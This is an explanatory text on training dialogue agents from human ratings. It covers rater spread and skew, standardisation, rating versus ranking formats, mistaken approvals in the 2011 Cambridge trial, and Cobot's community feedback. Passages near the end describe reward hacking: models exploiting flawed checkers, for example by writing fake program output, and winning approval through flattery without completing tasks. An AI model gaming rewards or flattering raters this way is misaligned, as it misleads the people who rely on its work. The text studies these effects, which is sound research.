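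The second distortion is spread. Individual raters differ from the average, and they differ most over mediocre work. The researchers estimated this from 7,200 translations, each rated by several Mechanical Turk workers. On a scale from 0 to 100, they drew each rating from a normal distribution with mean $s$ and variance $\lambda\,\sigma(s)^2$, where

$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50\\ 67 - 0.67s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

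and $\lambda = 1$ reproduces the human spread. The standard deviation is about 6 points for a translation with a true score of 10, but more than 33 for one with a score of 50. If one rating each goes to translations with true scores of 45 and 55, the worse one gets the higher rating about 40 per cent of the time. For scores of 5 and 15, this happens only 16 per cent of the time. Ratings are therefore least informative about the mediocre replies that a half-trained agent mostly produces.

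The third distortion is skew, which represents a harsh or lenient rater:

$$s' = s^{\rho}$$

With $s$ again between 0 and 1, $\rho$ above 1 lowers every score except 0 and 1, and $\rho$ below 1 raises them. For a very harsh rater with $\rho = 4$, 0.3 becomes 0.008 and 0.4 becomes 0.026.

Without distortion, training raised the average score by 2.82 points out of 100 for German and 1.08 for Chinese. The table shows how each distortion affected these gains.

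| Distortion | Setting | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse steps | six or more possible scores | none |
| Coarse steps | two possible scores | smaller, but still about a point or more |
| Spread | a fifth of the human variance | none |
| Spread | the full human variance | about 30% smaller |
| Skew | most settings | at most 10% smaller |
| Skew | very harsh ($\rho = 4$) | up to 35% smaller |
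| Skew | lenient ($\rho < 1$) | none for Chinese, up to 7% smaller for German |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that spread did the most harm. Their results also suggest that using more than six points on the scale adds little benefit, and they cite earlier work showing that very fine scales can demotivate raters without improving their ratings. Skew did little harm because a harsh rater still puts translations in the same order, and the baseline adjusts for the generally lower scores. Only extreme skew made the differences between most translations too small to learn from.

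The simulation was easier than real life because every rating in a run came from the same kind of rater, so harsh and lenient raters never alternated. Each rating also covered one sentence instead of a whole call, so spread in the ratings might do more harm in dialogue, where credit assignment is harder.

### A harsh rater and a lenient one

*LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a study of video quality, uses a standard model of how people rate. The rating that person $k$ gives to item $i$ is

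$$\pi_{ik} = q_i + \delta_k + \xi_{ik}$$

where $q_i$ is the item's true quality, $\delta_k$ is how lenient the person is, and $\xi_{ik}$ is random error. Suppose two people rate the same three replies on a five-point scale. The harsh one uses only 1 to 3 and the lenient one only 3 to 5.

| Reply | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Standardised score, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 3 | −1.22 |
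| Fair | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Good | 3 | 5 | +1.22 |

With raw scores, a good reply to the harsh rater earns the same reward as a poor reply to the lenient one. If both raters receive every reply equally often, the difference between them only adds noise. But suppose the agent tries the fair reply in a week when the lenient rater does 80 per cent of the rating, and the good reply in a week when the harsh rater does 80 per cent. The fair reply then averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and the good reply averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. The agent learns to give the fair reply because the lenient rater scored it more often. If the agent receives a rating for every reply, it can also increase its total reward by prolonging conversations with lenient raters.

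*Standardising* removes this effect. The developer subtracts each rater's own average from their ratings and divides by their own standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

The result, called a z-score, shows how good a reply was compared with the others the same person rated. Both raters' scores become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the good reply gets the highest reward whichever rater receives it.

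The calculation assumes that both raters saw conversations of similar quality. Suppose instead that they are equally strict, but one rated an early version of the agent, whose replies deserved 1, 2 and 3, and the other rated an improved version, whose replies deserved 3, 4 and 5. Standardising produces the same scores as before, so they no longer show the improvement. The early version's best reply, which deserved a 3, scores +1.22, while the improved version's reply that deserved a 4 scores 0. An agent trained on the combined data would learn to prefer the worse reply. This happens because a rater's average reflects both their leniency and the quality of what they saw, and subtracting it removes both. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning conversations to raters at random, or by giving all raters some of the same conversations.

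Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If someone gives nineteen 4s and one 5, the 5 becomes +4.4, more than three times the score of the good reply in the table. Standardising also does not correct the kind of skew that Nguyen and colleagues modelled, which changes the spacing between scores. With $\rho = 4$, replies with evenly spaced true qualities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 get unevenly spaced standardised scores of −0.91, −0.48 and +1.39.

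Standardising divides each user's ratings by that user's standard deviation, so it requires more than one rating per user. It therefore suits paid raters who score many conversations, but is of little use for a public service where most people leave a single rating.

### Five points or two translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared five-point and pairwise ratings. They chose 400 German sentences from TED talks for which two systems' English translations were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or marked no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether each rater was consistent.

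The table shows agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Ratings | Agreement between raters | Agreement of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point, raw | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Five-point, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
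| Pairwise, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons produced almost the same agreement between raters. Standardising the five-point ratings improved agreement significantly, which suggests that different students used different parts of the scale. Raters seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing pairs, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping only the most consistent raters helped far more than changing the format.

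The students found comparing pairs of translations slightly easier than rating single ones on a five-point scale. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), they gave the pairwise task an average of 5.7 and the five-point task 4.8. When rating single translations, they struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to score long sentences with few but serious errors. When comparing pairs, they had trouble if the translations were similar or equally bad. When the researchers dropped the translations that people disagreed about most, keeping at least 70 per cent, agreement rose to 0.32 for five-point ratings and 0.35 for pairs.

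Kreutzer and colleagues then used the judgements to improve a translation system that had never trained on TED talks. They standardised the five-point ratings, averaged them across raters and trained a reward model to predict the averages. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a second reward model on the pairs. Both models' predictions correlated only weakly with a standard measure of translation errors (0.22 and 0.13 in absolute value).

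Reinforcement learning with the five-point reward model raised the system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, and with the pairwise reward model to 27.8. Training directly on the 800 stored ratings, without a reward model, raised it only to 27.5. Using only ratings from the eight most consistent raters brought no further gain. For comparison, training on human reference translations of TED talks could have added up to 7 points.

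The five-point version still did better when the researchers replaced the human judgements with computed scores, reaching 28.2 compared with 27.8 for the pairwise version. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that people give better information on a five-point scale. It probably comes from how the reward models learn, and perhaps from the amount of data, since the five-point model had 800 examples and the pairwise model only 400 pairs. The five-point version scored almost the same with human ratings (28.1) as with computed ones (28.2), which suggests that inconsistent raters were not the main limitation. The shortage of ratings seems to have mattered much more, because the system reached 32.5 with unlimited computed rewards.

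These ratings had advantages that live ratings usually lack. The raters were fluent in both languages, the reward averaged several ratings, and the reward models also trained on 90,000 other translations with computed scores. An earlier attempt with the same kind of scale failed, although it used 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shopping site. The researchers suspected those ratings were unreliable.

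### When ratings and rankings conflict

Developers can convert ratings into comparisons by assuming that people prefer the answer they rated higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this assumption with 1,000 answers from a small language model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. For each pair, the researchers combined three people's judgements in each format.

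The two formats gave different results for 59 per cent of the pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. Still, the 41 per cent agreement is not much better than the 33 per cent expected by chance with the same numbers of ties and wins.

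Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the conflict between the two is probably ordinary disagreement. On comparisons alone, a single worker matched the verdict of three others only 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. When GPT-3.5 did both the rating and the comparing, its verdicts also conflicted in 58 per cent of 42,000 comparisons. It rated most answers 5 or 6, so 57 per cent of pairs were tied on ratings, and it preferred the lower-rated answer in only 9 per cent. Much of the conflict may therefore come from rating scales too coarse to show small differences between answers.

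The format used to evaluate answers also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against answers from a stronger model. When they compared answers directly, the ranking-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the ranking-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained one 5, so training on rankings looked better only in direct comparisons.

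In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts use both formats, so differences between raters could not explain the results. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, scored 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, judging qualities such as brushwork and composition. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's $W$ (1 means they all produced the same ranking), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements. The advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

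In the translation study, by contrast, the format made almost no difference to agreement between raters. This may be because people can recognise translation errors without seeing a second version, whereas artistic quality is easier to judge by comparison. If so, comparisons might help more in judging a chatbot's charm than in judging whether a caller got the right address, but neither study tested dialogue.

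### Using both

Comparisons order items well but don't show whether any of them is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined the two. They used the comparisons to calculate a position $q_i$ for each painting, and converted it to the five-point scale with

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a\,q_i + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To set $a$ and $b$, they used *anchors*, paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They also pulled the anchors' positions towards their ratings. Two different ways of calculating the positions gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors in the calculation and 0.28 without them.

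*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) takes a more general approach, with a statistical model that treats ratings and comparisons as two kinds of evidence about the same hidden score. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) consider which kind to request first when the aim is to find the best few of many candidates. Early on, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes little effort and shows roughly which candidates are good, while a comparison may be wasted on the two worst. Once the good candidates are known, comparisons separate them better. Their method beat the few existing alternatives in simulation.

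A dialogue team could choose between versions of an agent by first using live binary ratings to eliminate the bad ones, then having paid raters compare the rest. This would help select a finished agent, but it wouldn't provide a reward during a live call.

### How many raters are enough

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how reliability grows with the number of raters, for both written and spoken replies. Its material was closer to live dialogue than that of the other studies. It took 100 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, each with two alternative replies, and showed 94 outside raters the conversation up to that point. The raters scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100 that did not display the number. Half read the replies and the rest heard them in a synthetic voice.

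Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than from who rated them. With one rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, which Broukhim and colleagues class as poor. With three or four raters, it was moderate. With about nine, it was 0.74 for text, just below the 0.75 that counts as good, and 0.81 for speech, which is above it.

*PainterBench* (2026), which tests how well language models draw, gives a formula for the number of raters needed to reach 0.75:

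$$k = \left\lceil \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1} \right\rceil$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rater, and the brackets mean rounding up. With the figures from Broukhim and colleagues, the formula gives ten raters for text and seven for speech. Human ratings of drawings, with a single-rater reliability of 0.39, would need five. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends 10 to 20 people for ratings of words, which is consistent with the formula if single-rater reliability is about 0.2. Ranking whole systems can take many more raters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the ranking of five to seven systems became stable only with 100 to 200 raters.

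A live conversation has only one user, so any further ratings must come from outsiders who read or hear it afterwards, which takes much longer than pressing a key. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), crowd workers rated 200 conversations between people about films. A worker typically spent 23 minutes on a session of nine ratings and earned £3.75, or about two and a half minutes and 42 pence per rating. At that rate, ten ratings of one conversation would cost over £4.

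Outsiders may also judge replies differently from the user. In the study of chatbot replies, outsiders who read the text gave almost the same average score as the original users, though the two groups may have favoured different replies. Outsiders who heard the replies gave an average score 7 points higher. Readers and listeners preferred the same reply in only 53 of 100 exchanges, so ratings of transcripts may be a poor substitute for ratings from callers.

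Training doesn't require a reliable score for every conversation, because the algorithm averages over many. Suppose a developer can afford 100 ratings to estimate how well one policy performs, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.24. If the total variance of a rating is 1, then 100 conversations with one rating each give an average with a variance of 0.01. Ten conversations with ten ratings each give a variance of (0.24 + 0.76/10)/10, or about 0.03, because they cover fewer situations. If extra conversations cost nothing, as on a public service, collecting one rating from each of many callers is better. Several ratings per conversation make more sense when conversations are expensive, or when a developer needs dependable scores for testing a reward model. Averaging reduces random error but not mistakes that all raters share.

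## Mistaken ratings and their effect on learning

In the Cambridge trial of 2011, the system learned from every caller's rating, whether or not it was correct. The researchers knew what each caller had been told to find, so they could check afterwards how often the ratings were wrong. Because of what they found, the group discarded calls with conflicting ratings in its later trials.

### 2,960 calls in 24 days

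The system gave information about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars, with up to ten details for each. The callers came from Mechanical Turk. Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues explain in *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* that people recruited this way work remotely and under virtually no supervision. Each call had a randomly generated task, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, then getting its address, phone number and postcode. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls and rated each one 1 or 0.

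Gašić and colleagues compared the system's early progress with two fixed policies, which callers rated in separate trials. One policy was random, like the one the system started with, and was tested in 114 calls. The other had been fully trained on simulated callers and was tested in 466 calls. After 680 live calls, the learning system's success rate, averaged over the latest 400 calls, was significantly higher than the random policy's and not significantly different from that of the simulator-trained policy, whose simulator had taken several person-years to develop. The learning system was also at a slight disadvantage, because the speech recogniser got 22.9 per cent of words wrong during learning, compared with 20.9 per cent in the calls with the simulator-trained policy.

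The researchers then let the system keep learning. To their surprise, its success rate slowly rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls instead of levelling off. They also tracked two objective measures, partial and full completion of the assigned tasks. Both moved with the ratings early in the trial but diverged from them around call 1,500.

The cycle alone is weak evidence that something went wrong, since the whole trial covers only about two periods of it. With a success rate near 77 per cent, an average over 400 calls has a standard error of about two points, so swings of four points either way would be unremarkable even if nothing had changed. Four training runs with simulated callers also fluctuated considerably, although every reward in them was correct. The divergence between the ratings and the objective measures is harder to dismiss as chance, because both describe the same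 calls.

### Failures that callers don't notice

To see how reliable the ratings were, the researchers compared them with full task completion under all three policies. The bottom row of the table is the third-to-last row minus the second-to-last.

| | Random policy | Policy during learning | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
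| Task fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Complete tasks rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete tasks rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |
| Difference between the two rates | 54 points | 37 points | 26 points |

Callers were better at recognising failure when the system was bad. Their accuracy on incomplete tasks rose from 26 to 57 per cent, far too much to be chance. Their accuracy on complete tasks also rose, from 80 to 94 per cent, but that could be chance, since the random policy completed only about 20 tasks.

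Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers can easily spot a failure when the system behaves irrationally. Someone who asks whether a pub allows children and hears a phone number knows that the call is going badly. If the system fluently recommends a pub and reads out its address and phone number, the caller may not notice that the postcode is missing or that nobody mentioned a television. They also think irrational behaviour can lead callers to rate a call as a failure even when they got everything they needed.

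The table suggests another reason. Multiplying its rates shows that, out of every 100 calls, callers approved about 21 incomplete ones with the random policy, 26 during learning and 25 with the simulator-trained policy. The number of incomplete calls they rejected fell from 61 to 20 to 12. Better policies therefore mostly eliminated the failures that callers noticed, while the number of unnoticed failures hardly changed and made up a growing share of the total.

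Callers probably caused some of these failures themselves. The group later estimated that its testers strayed from their instructions in at least 20 per cent of calls, which is close to the number of unnoticed failures here. If a caller never asks for the postcode, the system has done nothing wrong, and the approval is a mistake only by the standard of the assigned task. But if a caller asks for a pub with a television and approves one without, the reward teaches the system something false. The trial's figures don't separate these two kinds of mistaken approval.

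Automatic checkers of language models' answers can become less accurate in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers and describes one that correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those from stronger models. The corresponding figures for the Cambridge callers are 74 per cent with the random policy and 32 per cent with the simulator-trained one. The checker had no correct answer to compare with, much like a caller who can't see the restaurant database. A developer who measures the accuracy of ratings at the start of training may therefore overestimate how accurate they will be later.

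### Was the speech recogniser to blame?

Speech recognition also got worse later in the trial, which could explain a fall in success without any change in the callers. To test this, Gašić and colleagues split the calls into two halves and estimated how the chance of a good rating depended on the share of misheard words. The system handled recognition errors significantly better in the second half, about as well as the simulator-trained policy. The policy had apparently kept improving, and poorer recognition may have hidden this.

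However, the researchers measured success in this analysis by the callers' ratings. If callers approve more failed calls as the system becomes smoother, some of the apparent improvement may be due to more lenient ratings. An analysis of completed tasks would have avoided this problem, but they report none. Poor speech recognition also doesn't explain why the ratings and the objective measures diverged, since a misheard request should make both worse.

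Two experiments tested the effect of mistaken ratings more directly. In the first, the researchers trained the system on simulated callers and gave it inaccurate rewards 30 per cent of the time. For comparison, they trained it with correct rewards but corrupted the callers' requests, at error rates between 0 and 50 per cent. The inaccurate rewards reduced success much more than the corrupted requests, which had only a slight effect. The system could detect a misunderstanding and ask the caller again, but it could not check whether a reward was correct.

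The second experiment used real ratings. The researchers trained a new policy offline on 1,952 of the live calls, and another on only the 1,362 of these in which the rating agreed with the check for full completion. They then tested both policies on 2,000 simulated calls with various rates of misunderstanding. The second policy was clearly better, although it had 30 per cent less data.

Based on the rates in the table, about nine in ten of the discarded calls would have been ones the caller approved even though the task was incomplete. The result is therefore good evidence that learning from such approvals reduces task completion. However, the test favoured the filtered policy, because the simulated callers judged success by whether the task was completed, which was also how its training calls were chosen. Neither experiment shows what happened around call 1,500. The researchers give one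 set of error rates for the whole live trial, so it's unknown whether callers made more mistakes after that point.

The group's next trial, in 2013, used only calls in which the rating agreed with the task check, and the system learned smoothly. Gašić and colleagues attribute the earlier trouble to inconsistent feedback. But the 2013 trial stopped after 1,274 calls, before the point where the measures diverged in 2011, and it used a different dialogue system and a different amount of exploration. Su and colleagues compared a system that learned from every rating with one that asked for ratings only when unsure. The first did worse, and they also suspect unreliable feedback was the reason. They describe both systems' performance as broadly flat up to 850 calls, also too few to reveal a cycle like the one in 2011.

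### Random mistakes slow learning

Suppose a reply leads to a completed task with probability $p$, and the caller presses the wrong key with probability $e$, whatever happened in the call. The average rating is then

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If one reply completes the task 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, accurate ratings give them averages that differ by 10 points. If callers press the wrong key 10 per cent of the time, the difference shrinks to 8 points, and at 30 per cent it shrinks to 4. The better reply still has the higher average, so with enough calls the system will find it. At an error rate of 50 per cent the ratings contain no information, and above that the worse reply has the higher average.

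Real callers wrongly approve far more often than they wrongly reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes such errors with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true reward turns into each observed one. For ratings of 1 and 0, two numbers are enough: the chance $h$ that a caller approves a complete call, and the chance $f$ that a caller approves an incomplete one. The average rating becomes

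$$f + (h-f)\,p$$

so the difference between two replies shrinks by the factor $h - f$. Statisticians call this factor *Youden's index*, or $J$. It is the bottom row of the table, and it fell from 0.54 with the random policy to 0.37 during learning and 0.26 with the simulator-trained policy. If the simulated system's inaccurate rewards were simply reversed, its $J$ was $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, close to that of the real callers.

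In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how $J$ affects learning in language models trained with automatic checkers. In their mathematical model, wrong answers die out as long as $J$ is above zero, and a lower $J$ only makes this take longer. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero the wrong answers take over. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted some of the rewards, learning turned to unlearning at zero, as predicted. By this theory, the Cambridge callers' ratings were good enough to improve the system throughout, though more slowly as it got better. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training, in which case $J$ gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

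Slower learning matters more in live training, where conversations are limited, than in experiments with plentiful scored answers. Gašić and colleagues point out that with unlimited conversations, reinforcement learning only needs rewards to be right on average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate random errors delayed a language model's progress in arithmetic but had little effect on its final performance. A full training run in that study used 128,000 scored answers, more than 40 times the number of calls in the 2011 trial.

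The callers' error rates can be used to estimate the delay. The figures that follow are arithmetic, not results of the trial. If callers approve 94 per cent of complete calls and 57 per cent of incomplete ones, a policy that completes 60 per cent of tasks gets an average rating of

$$0.60 \times 0.94 + 0.40 \times 0.57 = 0.792$$

and a policy that completes 50 per cent gets 0.755. A true difference of 10 points has become 3.7. To make the observed difference twice its standard error, a developer who could check every task would need about 200 calls with each policy. A developer who had only the ratings would need about 1,020, or five times as many. With the error rates for the simulator-trained policy, it would take almost nine times as many.

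Even with plenty of data, training can tolerate only so many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. A model from the Qwen family reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so this tolerance may be partly specific to that family.

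*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a case close to the Cambridge callers, with a checker that rejected 5 per cent of correct programs and accepted 50 per cent of incorrect ones. The best average reward on the tests during training was 0.878, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5 per cent. This small difference is weak evidence that the extra errors did little harm, because the measure is not very sensitive. The best average was still 0.781 when both rates were 50 per cent and the checker's verdicts carried no information. Most of these figures come from single runs.

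### When an extra question no longer pays

Mistaken ratings slow learning, and if the reward has other parts, they also change the balance between the rating and those parts. In the Cambridge formula, they affect the 20 points for a success but not the point lost per turn, so they change how much a success counts relative to a turn.

At the rates from the learning period, a complete call earns an average of 20 × 0.94 = 18.8 points from the rating, and an incomplete one earns 20 × 0.57 = 11.4. Completing the task therefore adds an average of 7.4 points, not the 20 that the designers intended. A question that takes one more turn reduces the reward by one point, so asking it raises the average reward only if it increases the chance of completion by more than 1/7.4, or 13.5 percentage points. With accurate ratings, the threshold would be 5 percentage points.

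Suppose that checking the type of food raises completion from 60 to 70 per cent but subtracts one point from the reward. If the ratings are accurate, the higher completion rate adds two points, so the system learns to check. With the callers' ratings it adds only 0.74, and the system learns not to. More calls won't correct this, because the policy without the check does earn a higher reward under the callers' ratings.

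The table gives the same calculation for each set of error rates.

| Ratings | Value of completing the task | Gain in completion needed to justify one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 points | 5 percentage points |
| As with the random policy | 10.8 points | 9.3 percentage points |
| As during learning | 7.4 points | 13.5 percentage points |
| As with the simulator-trained policy | 5.2 points | 19.2 percentage points |

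Even purely random mistakes have this effect. If callers press the wrong key 30 per cent of the time, completing the task is worth 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 points. Random error leaves the best choice unchanged when a single reply is judged only by its rating, but it can change the best choice when the reward also counts turns. A designer who knew the error rates could compensate by raising the bonus, but the rates change as the system learns.

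This might have contributed to the cycle of 2011, though nobody has tested this explanation. As the system becomes smoother, checking details improves its ratings less. If it then stops checking and makes obvious mistakes, callers notice failures again, and checking improves its ratings again. GP-Sarsa would adapt to such changes slowly, because it assumes constant noise and so gives ratings from the first day as much weight as recent ones.

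### Mistakes that favour some behaviour

Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it depends on the question or on anything else in the answer. Callers approved 26 per cent of incomplete calls with one policy and 68 per cent with another, so their mistakes were at least partly systematic. The mistakes would have been random if callers had approved 57 per cent of incomplete calls regardless of how the system behaved.

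Systematic errors can change which reply gets the best average rating, even if only the ratings count. Suppose callers rate an abrupt system as they rated the random policy, and a fluent system as they rated the learning one. If the abrupt system completes 60 per cent of tasks, its average rating is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.58. If the fluent system completes 50 per cent, its average is 0.76. Training on the ratings would favour the fluent system, although it fails more often. The example exaggerates the effect, since a system that completes 60 per cent of tasks could hardly be as erratic as the random policy. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses a general model of reward errors that covers this case, in which the best policy for the distorted rewards differs from the best policy for the true ones.

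Egashira and colleagues studied how systematic errors affect a whole training run by training language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add chosen mistakes to the checking and still measure true accuracy. With a correct checker, the models' scores rose from about 20 to 90 per cent of the maximum reward.

When the checker also accepted near misses, progress stopped early. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, and since nearly everything earned the same reward, the models had little to learn from. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", a model learned to open with that word but still did most of the sums correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for training with correct rewards.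 When the word was "python", the model wrote lines that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

Rewarding "certainly" did limited damage because the word tended to accompany careful written working, whereas rewarding "python" reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. The effect also depends on how often the model uses the expression before training. An unhelpful expression that is rare at first mostly fades, because the model seldom produces it and correct answers receive more reward.

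The overall error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models towards consistently high or low answers. Similarly, a rater who overlooks only one kind of failure might do more damage than one who makes more mistakes of various kinds.

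Wrongly rejecting good answers was much less harmful than wrongly approving bad ones. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. Based on the rates for the learning period, about nine in ten of the Cambridge callers' errors were of the more harmful kind, approving incomplete calls.

A model does not necessarily learn to exploit a checker's mistaken approvals. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that accept some incorrect programs. Nearly half of the unearned reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of the three model families. This may be because the tests still separated good programs from bad ones on average. The errors in these tests had arisen naturally, unlike the easily triggered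 errors that Egashira and colleagues had planted.

The 2011 system shows no clear sign that it learned to win undeserved approval either. Callers approved 57 per cent of its incomplete calls, compared with 68 per cent for the simulator-trained policy, which never learned from human ratings. The comparison is rough because the 57 per cent includes the system's erratic early calls. But the ratings trained the system only to choose among eleven actions. A language model can also learn to change its wording, so it has many more ways to win approval without completing the task, including flattery.

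## Teachers who disagree, lose interest or change their minds

When a Cambridge caller approved a failed call, the researchers could find the mistake by comparing the rating with the task. Nobody can check a rating of a joke this way. People disagree about which jokes they like, and someone who likes a joke now may be tired of it by next week, so their ratings, though sincere, give the agent no stable target.

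In 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs let an online community train a chat program called Cobot, and found that its teachers disagreed, lost interest and changed their minds. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes the first five months.

### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world, laid out like a mansion, where people met to chat and could type gestures such as hugs. Cobot appeared there as just another user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that people interacted with Cobot more than with anyone else in the room, largely because it could tell them who talked to whom. At first, though, it rarely spoke unless someone spoke to it.

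From 10 May to 10 October 2000, Cobot also spoke unprompted. Every few minutes, a learning algorithm chose one of nine actions. Three of these were staying silent, commenting on the room ("It sure is quiet"), and introducing two people Cobot had never seen interact. Four started a topic, either by proposing sports or politics or by quoting a *Boston Globe* sentence about one of them. The other two started a *roll call*, a local word game in which someone announces, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot built its roll calls from a noun or a verb phrase in the recent conversation.

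Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Gestures such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but with less weight. The algorithm credited feedback to the action it had chosen most recently. Over the five months it chose 63,123 actions and recorded 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 people, so about 95 per cent of its actions received no feedback.

Some of the feedback was for behaviour that the algorithm did not control. Cobot answered questions and chatted as before, and if someone hugged it for a witty answer, the algorithm might credit the hug to an earlier remark about sports. Isbell and colleagues treat this as noise and don't report how common it was. The noise would cancel out if such hugs came equally often after every action. But if a roll call got people talking to Cobot, the algorithm would also credit the roll call with hugs from the conversation that followed.

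### One policy or 254

Suppose 60 per cent of users rate a joke +1 and 40 per cent rate it −1, while everyone rates a plain remark 0. The joke averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a single shared policy learns to joke with everybody, and more ratings only make that result more certain. An agent that talks to one identified user at a time can joke with the 60 per cent and speak plainly to the rest, which raises its average reward to 0.6.

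Suppose 60 per cent of an audience likes a joke and rates it +1, while the rest dislike it and rate it −1. The pooled ratings would look the same if everyone liked the joke but pressed the wrong key 40 per cent of the time. Only repeated ratings from the same people can separate disagreement from error. The average reward can also rise simply because people leave. If half of those who dislike the joke leave, its fans make up 75 per cent of the remaining audience, and the average rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

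Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate value function, the set of estimates Cobot used to choose its actions. They knew that people's tastes differed and saw no reason to make the algorithm learn this. A shared function would also have had to represent which of about 250 people were present, with fewer than 700 training examples a month. The researchers feared that users would lose interest if their feedback had no visible effect. Separate functions also limited the influence of a few very active trainers, whom the researchers had correctly expected.

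Several people were usually in the room at once, so Cobot chose from a mixture of their policies. For the method, the Cobot papers refer to Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, which treats the policy as a vote:

$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\,v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

Here $v_s(x,a)$ is the share of user $s$'s vote that goes to action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\alpha_s(x)$ is how much of their influence the user gives to that situation. Each user's influence adds up to 1 over all situations, so someone who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's doesn't get twice the influence. This also deals with differences in how people use a scale. The algorithm calculates the votes from each user's rewards in such a way that nobody could do better by exaggerating.

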